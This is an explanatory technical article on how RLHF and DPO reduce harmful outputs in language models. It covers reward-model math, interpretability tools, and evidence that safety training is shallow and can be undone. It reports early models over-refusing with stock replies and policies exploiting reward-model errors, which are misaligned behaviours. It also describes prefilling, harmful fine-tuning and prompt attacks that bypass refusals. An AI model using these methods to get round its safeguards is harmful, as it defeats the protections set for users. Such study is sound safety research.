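# How RLHF suppresses harmful outputs in language models: what is known about the mechanism

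## What RLHF is and what it means to suppress an output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements about which of several responses is better, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Companies that build chat assistants use RLHF and related methods for many purposes, including safety. An assistant trained this way is much less likely to write abuse or help with a crime. Anyone can confirm this effect by testing outputs, but researchers understand much less well how the training changes the network to produce it.

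### The base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(*y* | *x*), is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a source of these probabilities.

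Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, by raising the probability of whichever token came next. The result is a base model. This objective does not distinguish good text from bad. The web contains insults, fraud scripts and instructions for dangerous things, and a model that predicts the web well has to predict those too. Given the opening of an abusive rant, a base model will tend to continue it with more abuse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes predicting the next token on a web page as a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

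Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a milder example in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should represent that fact but should not assert the misconception in half of its answers. They see training on preferences as selecting desired behaviour from a much wider stock of knowledge and abilities. This hints at a difficulty, since selecting some behaviours need not remove the others.

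### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

The standard RLHF pipeline has three stages, which Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The first is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses, using roughly 13,000 prompts. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on much better text.

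The next stage fits the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

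Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers fit *r* to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change it.

The signal is noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In similar work at the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

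Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

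The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. How much the penalty matters in practice varies. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might have been unnecessary.

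Reinforcement learning on large models is costly and often unstable, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a bad one can spoil everything after it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both problems. The objective above has an exact mathematical solution, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to express the reward in terms of the policy itself. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that needs only the preference pairs:

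$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the current model ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty still enters through the reference model in the two ratios.

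Academic groups can afford to use DPO, so much of what researchers know about the mechanism of safety training comes from open models trained with DPO or with supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas RLHF learns from responses the model generates during training. A finding about one is therefore evidence about the other, but not proof.

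### What early tests of behaviour found

The first published results were more mixed than RLHF's later reputation suggests. Ouyang and colleagues tested 175-billion-parameter models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations, and scored the outputs with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. When the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Human raters confirmed the first two results.

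This pattern makes sense because the labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness during training, and the developers had not yet tried to make the model decline harmful instructions. RLHF had made the model better at doing what the prompt asked, whether the request was harmful or harmless.

To train for harmlessness directly, Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful responses from models of up to 52 billion parameters and to mark the more harmful of two replies. They trained some models with RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then had crowdworkers compare the models in conversation. The models trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke. Those trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful and still very helpful. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, found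 in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that models trained with RLHF became harder to provoke as their size increased from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Plain language models and models that were only prompted to behave well showed no such trend.

Bai and colleagues reported a failure that is relevant to the mechanism. At an earlier stage of their project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Their explanation was that a model can score very well on harmful prompts by saying it cannot answer, which requires little more than learning to classify requests as harmful. The data encouraged this because crowdworkers had picked the worse response at each turn, so the comparisons contained plenty of information about what to avoid but almost none about what a thoughtful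 reply to a harmful request would look like.

Later work under tighter controls found even less effect on toxicity in some models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four open base models (Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B) on about 100,000 comparisons from the dataset that Bai and colleagues had released. They measured toxicity before training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO. For each prompt they drew five responses and kept the highest toxicity score, so the measure leans towards the worst case. Toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell again after PPO or DPO, leaving a negligible net change.

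Li and colleagues attribute this to the data. Of the preferred responses, 5.7% were highly toxic by Perspective API's score, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred responses, including the toxic ones, while the comparison stage pushes it towards the less toxic response in each pair. The two effects roughly cancelled out. After training, the models missed fewer morally wrong actions when asked to identify them, but they agreed with stereotyped statements far more often.

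These were small models trained on general-purpose data, and results differ in other set-ups. *HRLAIF* (2024) used AI feedback in place of human labels and measured toxic responses to 6,500 prompts about minority groups. The share of toxic responses fell from 1.84% after supervised fine-tuning to 0.76% with the basic method and 0.61% with a variant aimed at harmlessness. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison with Li and colleagues, but both sets of results are consistent with RLHF having no built-in tendency towards safety and moving a model towards whatever the comparisons reward.

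### How practice has changed

Few leading developers in 2026 rely on the 2022 recipe in its original form. One change came from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels for harmlessness with the judgments of an AI model applying a list of written principles. That list has since grown into a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models and state that the document plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses it to generate synthetic training data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

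Developers also train models on reasoning. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, developers place a written safety policy in the prompt and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to reason about the policy without being shown it. In similar work at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

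The target of the training has moved too. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a weakness of o3, which OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. Asked a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnics, o3 answered in full. Asked more bluntly for the same information, it refused. For GPT-5 the company replaced the refusal target with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

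$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score *s* falls with the severity of any policy violation, and the helpfulness score *h* counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers. Because a dangerous answer gets no reward even if it is helpful, and a bare refusal gets little even if it is safe, the best strategy for a borderline request is often a partial, high-level answer. In a controlled comparison of two otherwise identical models, this training improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. The shift extends beyond one company. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that moves beyond bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

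None of this settles how the network produces the safer behaviour. The reward in the OpenAI scheme depends on the prompt and the final answer, as it did in 2022, and a written constitution shapes training through data and rankings. Two networks with identical outputs would receive identical rewards, even if one could no longer write the harmful text and the other still could but didn't. The newer methods make the mechanism somewhat harder to study, because much of the existing work relies on counting refusals, and partial answers are harder to detect and count.

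### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at each token position and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the more likely that token is to come next.

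Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Attention heads copy information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can reflect a word at its beginning. MLP neurons work at a single position. Each one has a fixed input vector *k* and a fixed output vector *v*. The neuron fires more or less strongly depending on how well the residual stream *x* matches *k*, and it adds *v* to the stream scaled by that strength. The whole MLP block in a layer is the sum of these contributions:

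$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here σ is the neuron's activation function. In GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019 that appears often in this literature, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each of the 24 layers has 4,096 such neurons. A neuron whose output vector points towards the vectors for swear words makes swearing more likely when it fires.

A direction is a vector in this same space whose strength tracks some concept or behaviour. Researchers measure how much of a direction is present by taking its dot product with the residual stream. Many neurons can each contribute a little to one direction, as seems to happen with refusal, so a direction need not line up with any individual neuron.

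### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether those activations encode some property. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, ran GPT2-medium on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They averaged the last-layer residual stream over each comment and trained a linear probe on the results. The probe reached 94% accuracy on comments held back from training. Toxicity is therefore easy to detect from the activations, and the probe's weights give a candidate "toxicity direction".

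The probe does not show that GPT2-medium uses this direction to generate text. A classifier can rely on anything that correlates with the label, whether or not later computation depends on it. To find out what causes the output, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the output changes.

Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose an aligned model explains how to poison a rat but refuses to explain how to poison a person. Researchers record the residual stream during the refusal, then run the rat question again and overwrite the stream at one layer and one token position with the recorded version. If the model now refuses the rat question, the copied activations are enough on their own to cause the refusal. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where in the model the refusal forms. The recorded activations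 can also come from a different model, such as the base model that the aligned one was trained from, if the two share an architecture.

Ablation removes a component or a direction to test whether a behaviour persists without it. In a similar experiment, Lee and colleagues gave GPT2-medium 1,199 prompts that elicit extremely toxic text and subtracted a scaled copy of their probe's toxicity direction from the last layer as the model generated text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting the output vector of a single MLP neuron instead lowered it to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction showed that it can influence the model's output as well as correlate with toxicity.

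An intervention that damages a network badly enough will stop it from producing toxic text along with every other kind. A causal claim based on an intervention therefore deserves less trust unless researchers check that the model still handles ordinary text. Lee and colleagues tested how well their altered model predicted Wikipedia text and found it only slightly worse (a perplexity of 23.6 against 21.7, where lower is better).

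### Three meanings of "suppression"

In 2022, Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or focuses it on a subset of what it could already do, though they called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined. They also worried that their models were aligned only "on the surface". With the parts and tools above, we can be more specific about what might have happened to a harmful capability that no longer shows in the outputs.

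RLHF might have erased the model's ability to produce harmful text. The weights that supported this ability would then have changed so much that no prompt or intervention on the activations could recover it, and restoring it would take about as much training as teaching it from scratch.

The capability might be intact but blocked. The neurons and directions that produce harmful text would still be there, and training would have added something that keeps them from firing or diverts the model into a refusal. If so, a small, targeted intervention should bring the harmful text back. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT2-medium after DPO, describing the capability as bypassed. Suppression should also fail on requests that don't trigger the block.

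Training might instead have reorganised the capability. The network would still contain what it needs to produce the text, but in a different form, perhaps spread over different neurons or tied to different concepts. A probe fitted to the base model would then do badly on the aligned model, while a new probe fitted to the aligned model would do well. Patching in activations from the base model would have weak or garbled effects. Researchers could easily mistake reorganisation for erasure if they looked only where the base model kept the capability.

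The answer may differ between kinds of harm, even within one model. Swearing depends on a few words that are common in other contexts, whereas instructions for a dangerous procedure depend on many separate facts. A single intervention that restores the harmful text without retraining the model on it rules out erasure for that text, but a failure to restore it may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right intervention.

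## How the training objective lowers the probability of harmful responses

The RLHF objective favors high-scoring responses and penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. The optimal policy under this objective has an exact formula, which gives how much training should lower the probability of a harmful response. Real training does not reach this optimum, and the deviation sometimes makes harmful responses more likely.

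### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt and treat every possible response *y* as an option with reward *r*(*y*). The task is to choose probabilities that maximise the objective and add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation using a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

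$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for log π(*y*) gives log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of a response is its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β, rescaled by *Z*(*x*) so that the total is one. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible text, but it cancels when we compare two responses *a* and *b*:

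$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If harmful responses all have the same reward, the optimal policy makes them less likely as a group but keeps the ratios between their probabilities the same as in the reference model. The objective therefore doesn't require the model to lose the underlying capability. A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy.

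### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule also multiplies an old probability by a weight and renormalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence and the optimum as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice.

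On this reading, the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward model, because without it the best policy would still collapse onto the highest-scoring response. The penalty preserves the variety of the reference model's text, including some of the harmful text. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers could instead define a target that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse and keeps the rest in proportion. A finite reward can't produce that target, because its exponential is always greater than zero.

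The Bayesian view also separates two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward model misjudges some responses, or the target may be right but training fails to reach it.

### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the reference model gives a harmful response with probability 0.3 and refuses with probability 0.7. The reward model scores the harmful response lower than the refusal, and the difference divided by β is 8. The odds of a harmful response become (0.3/0.7) × e<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.00014. The probability is almost the same, so 10,000 samples would contain about 1.4 harmful responses on average.

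Suppose the user disguises the request and the reward model fails to detect that the response is harmful. The gap is then 0, the multiplier is 1, and the probability stays at 0.3. If the reward model scored the harmful response slightly higher, by a scaled gap of 1, training would raise its probability to 0.54.

| Scaled reward gap in favour of refusing | Probability of the harmful response | Expected cases in 10,000 samples |
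|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 | 5,400 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 550 |
| 4 | 0.0078 | 78 |
| 8 | 0.00014 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0.0000026 | 0.026 |

The objective therefore makes harmful responses less likely but does not reduce their probability to zero. Once the probability is small, each further tenfold reduction requires the gap in scaled reward to grow by another 2.3. A gap of 8 would still leave about 140 harmful responses in a million such requests, although a test with a few hundred samples would probably include none.

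The formula also implies that training suppresses harmful responses only where the reward model gives them low scores. This is slightly too pessimistic for a real network, which uses the same weights for every prompt, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. Learning to refuse a plainly worded harmful request may therefore carry over to a disguised version, although the formula gives no reason to expect this. DPO has no separate reward model, but the problem remains. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy generalises beyond its training distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

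### What a small remaining probability allows

A probability of 0.00014 describes one fixed prompt. A user who can choose the prompt may be able to raise it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about when this is possible. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

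$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight α is the probability of the ill-behaved component before any prompt, and it may be tiny. After a prompt *s*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of that component by *P*<sub>−</sub>(*s*)/*P*<sub>+</sub>(*s*). A prompt that the ill-behaved component is much more likely to produce than the well-behaved one therefore shifts the model towards ill-behaved responses.

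The theorem needs two more assumptions. On a behaviour scale from −1 to 1, the ill-behaved component must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The components must also remain distinguishable: however much text from *P*<sub>−</sub> has gone before, the next sentence from *P*<sub>−</sub> must favour *P*<sub>−</sub> over *P*<sub>+</sub> on average by more than a fixed amount of log-probability, *d*. (The paper calls this amount β, which is already the penalty coefficient here.) Under these assumptions, some prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average score below γ + ε:

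$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With *d* = 5 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed length is about 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million and about 6.3 if it is one in a trillion. Making the behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences. Sampling *n* responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log *n*)/*d* to the length.

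Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, using two traits, agreeableness and anti-immigration views. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so in place of *P*<sub>−</sub> they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. Prompts made of text expressing that behaviour moved the chat model's output towards the copy's within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. Their estimate of *d* was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that RLHF makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt, which would offset some of the benefit.

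The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every prompt while remaining distinguishable from the other component. The mixture by itself assumes very little, since any distribution can be split into two parts. But if safety training produced a model that reliably broke off and refused even after pages of harmful text, no component of that model could meet both requirements, even though every harmful sentence would still have a non-zero probability. The theorem therefore requires more than a non-zero probability, although the paper's abstract might suggest that this is enough.

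The paper describes other limits to its guarantee, which covers only the next sentence and assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score. The guarantee also assumes that developers control the model only through training and prompts, so it does not apply to systems that adjust the model's activations as it runs.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Mission Impossible*, but they model longer passages instead of single sentences. They divide each prompt into a concept and the wording around it, and let an attacker change only the wording. They assume that a model can still produce harmful passages after safety training. In support, they cite earlier experiments that recovered such passages from aligned models by changing how tokens are sampled. Both proofs assume that the harmful behaviour survives safety training, so neither is evidence that it survives in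 any particular model.

### Training that stops before the optimum

In practice β can be as small as 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, and the optimum then describes the trained model poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time, a fairly weak preference. Dividing that gap by 0.001 gives 1,000, so the optimum would multiply the odds of the worse response by e<sup>−1000</sup>. Harmful responses that the reward model scored low would effectively never appear. When models trained with such a small penalty still produce harmful text, either the reward model did not score it low or training ended well before the optimum.

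*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. However, the proof that training converges to the Bayesian posterior probably doesn't cover early stopping. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account does not explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

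Incomplete training affects rare harmful responses the most. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, observe that reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad response's probability only when the model samples that response. In the worked example, the first 10,000 samples would include about 3,000 harmful responses, while 10,000 samples near the end of training would include one or two. After that, the probability of harmful responses falls mainly through side effects, such as when training lowers the probability of similar responses or raises the probability of good ones.

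The demonstration used DistilGPT2, a very small model, with a single prompt ("This man is a") and outputs of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. There were few enough possible outputs to calculate the total probability of a list of bad words exactly instead of estimating it. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that used a second model to find low-reward outputs, and then trained against them, kept reducing it to a much lower level. The average reward was nearly identical for all the methods, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the difference. The same sampling problem occurs in larger models.

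Training can also move the model towards a distribution other than the optimal one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks in which each output is either valid or invalid. Its qualitative prediction is that if β is small and the network cannot represent the optimum exactly, training tends to collapse onto a few valid outputs, because one fixed sequence is much easier to learn than a reweighted version of the whole reference distribution. In safety training, the equivalent might be a stock refusal, which would make harmful responses rare without reweighting the reference distribution as the formula prescribes.

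### Losses that fix only the gap

DPO and related methods have a further problem, because their losses depend on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and many different policies have the same gap. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with three possible responses, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data include a preference for B over A and never mention C. One policy that satisfies the preference has A at 0.14, B at 0.56 and C still at 0.3, while another has A at 0.05, B at 0.2 and C at 0.75. The DPO loss is identical for both because B is four times as likely as A in each. If C is harmful, only the first policy is acceptable, because the second makes C more likely than it was at the start.

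Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how training arrives at such outcomes. Let *g<sub>w</sub>* and *g<sub>l</sub>* be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, meaning the directions in weight space that raise each one fastest. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

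$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

where *C* is a positive number that includes the step size. The change in the gap is *C*‖*g<sub>w</sub>* − *g<sub>l</sub>*‖², which is never negative, so the gap grows as intended. The individual changes depend on the inner product ⟨*g<sub>w</sub>*, *g<sub>l</sub>*⟩, which is large when the same weight changes affect both responses. The paper calls this dependence gradient entanglement.

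Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The changes are then −1 and −4 in units of *C*, so both responses become less likely. If the lengths are swapped, the changes are +4 and +1, so the rejected response becomes more likely even though training is reducing the loss. In safety training, the rejected response could be the harmful one.

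Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise text with several such losses. Under all of them, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers tended to rise and fall together, and with DPO both usually fell. In a smaller test with GPT-2 small, the preferred answer became more likely when the two answers were single words ("Positive" and "Negative"). When both answers continued with the same words, the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. Neither task involved harmful text, but preference pairs for safety often share much of their wording too.

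The fall in the preferred response's probability is called likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to responses that are just as good. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", using a single prompt in each run. On average across ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the words that gained the most probability.

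This happens because the model chooses a token by comparing its final residual stream with a vector for each token. A token's log-probability rises in proportion to how well its vector matches the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so the subtraction removes much of it. What remains may point towards unrelated words or even towards "Yes".

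Using DPO to train a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused many unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on requests held back from training.

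Filtering the training data largely solved the problem. The researchers measured how similar the two responses in each pair were in the model's internal representations and kept only the 5% of pairs that were least similar. DPO on that subset raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that trained the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less. DPO therefore does not always cause this failure, but it is a risk when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still propose new training methods partly to avoid it.

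RLHF with a separate reward model is less exposed to this problem because it uses the pairwise loss only to fit the reward model. A harmful response that becomes more likely will start to appear in the policy's own samples, and the reward model will give it a low score if it detects the harm.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers often try to improve the reward model's recognition of harmful responses by retraining it in rounds. They train the policy, collect preferences on its new responses, retrain the reward model on those preferences, and repeat. In principle this should teach the reward model to recognize harmful responses it misses, because they show up among the policy's new responses.

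Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the training objective can instead raise the probability of harmful responses. In iterative RLHF, the policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so a change to the policy affects its reward both directly, through the current score, and indirectly, by changing the next reward model. Standard algorithms ignore the indirect effect. They push the policy towards responses that the current reward model overrates, and the retrained reward model may then reinforce the error. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. To prevent it, they add a correction for the indirect effect that lowers the score of responses the reward model seems to overrate.

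In a simulation with a known true reward and a small neural reward model, standard training first approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected version converged. A second experiment ran 500 rounds of training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing the best of eight responses each time as a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Another AI model compared the resulting policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness. Leaving out ties, the corrected policy won 63% of comparisons with the standard one when the correction used the true preferences, and 55% when it used estimates of them. These results support the correction, but the experiments did not measure harmful responses or show that a large model's safety training would collapse.

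*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found, more encouragingly, that the policy exploited reward errors less from round to round as the reward model became more accurate, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds. These results came from simulations in which a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human judgement. The two findings may be compatible, because retraining on the policy's mistakes helps only if the reward model can learn from them. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger one made policies from standard training much better aligned.

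## Why the change is concentrated in the first words of a response

The formulas in the previous section assign one probability to a whole response, so they don't show where in the response the change occurs. In the worked example, training reduced the probability of a harmful response from 0.3 to 0.00014, a factor of about 2,100. Since that probability is a product over tokens, training could do this by making the first token about 2,100 times less likely and leaving the rest unchanged, or by making each of 100 tokens about 7% less likely. A test that samples responses to ordinary requests would not distinguish the two resulting models. They differ once a response is past its first token, because the first model then continues it exactly as the base model would.

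Researchers call the first pattern shallow alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response. There is strong evidence for it in ordinary chat models, but it is much less clear whether it is unavoidable.

### The evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

The term comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared two base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained chat versions. The test set contained 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The chat versions nearly always began with a stock refusal. Llama's opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

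Beginning a response with one of these stock phrases greatly reduced harmful answers, even in base models that had received no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even the shorter opening "I apologize" lowered both rates to about 14%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to comply. A developer could therefore produce most of the measured safety by changing only the opening.

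That experiment shows that a shortcut exists. To test whether real safety training uses it, Qi and colleagues obtained a harmful answer to each instruction from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token predictions at each token of these answers. In both model families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. The behaviour of Llama's chat version was consistent with this. It continued harmfully in 42% of cases when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when it began with the first 40.

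In the same study, fine-tuning the aligned chat version of Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and their probabilities changed most. To test whether these changes were only a side effect of the damage, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a loss that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens very little. The harmfulness rate then ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning, so most of the damage depended on changes to the opening tokens.

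These are old, small models, but newer ones share the weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of chat models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, once a response contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens.

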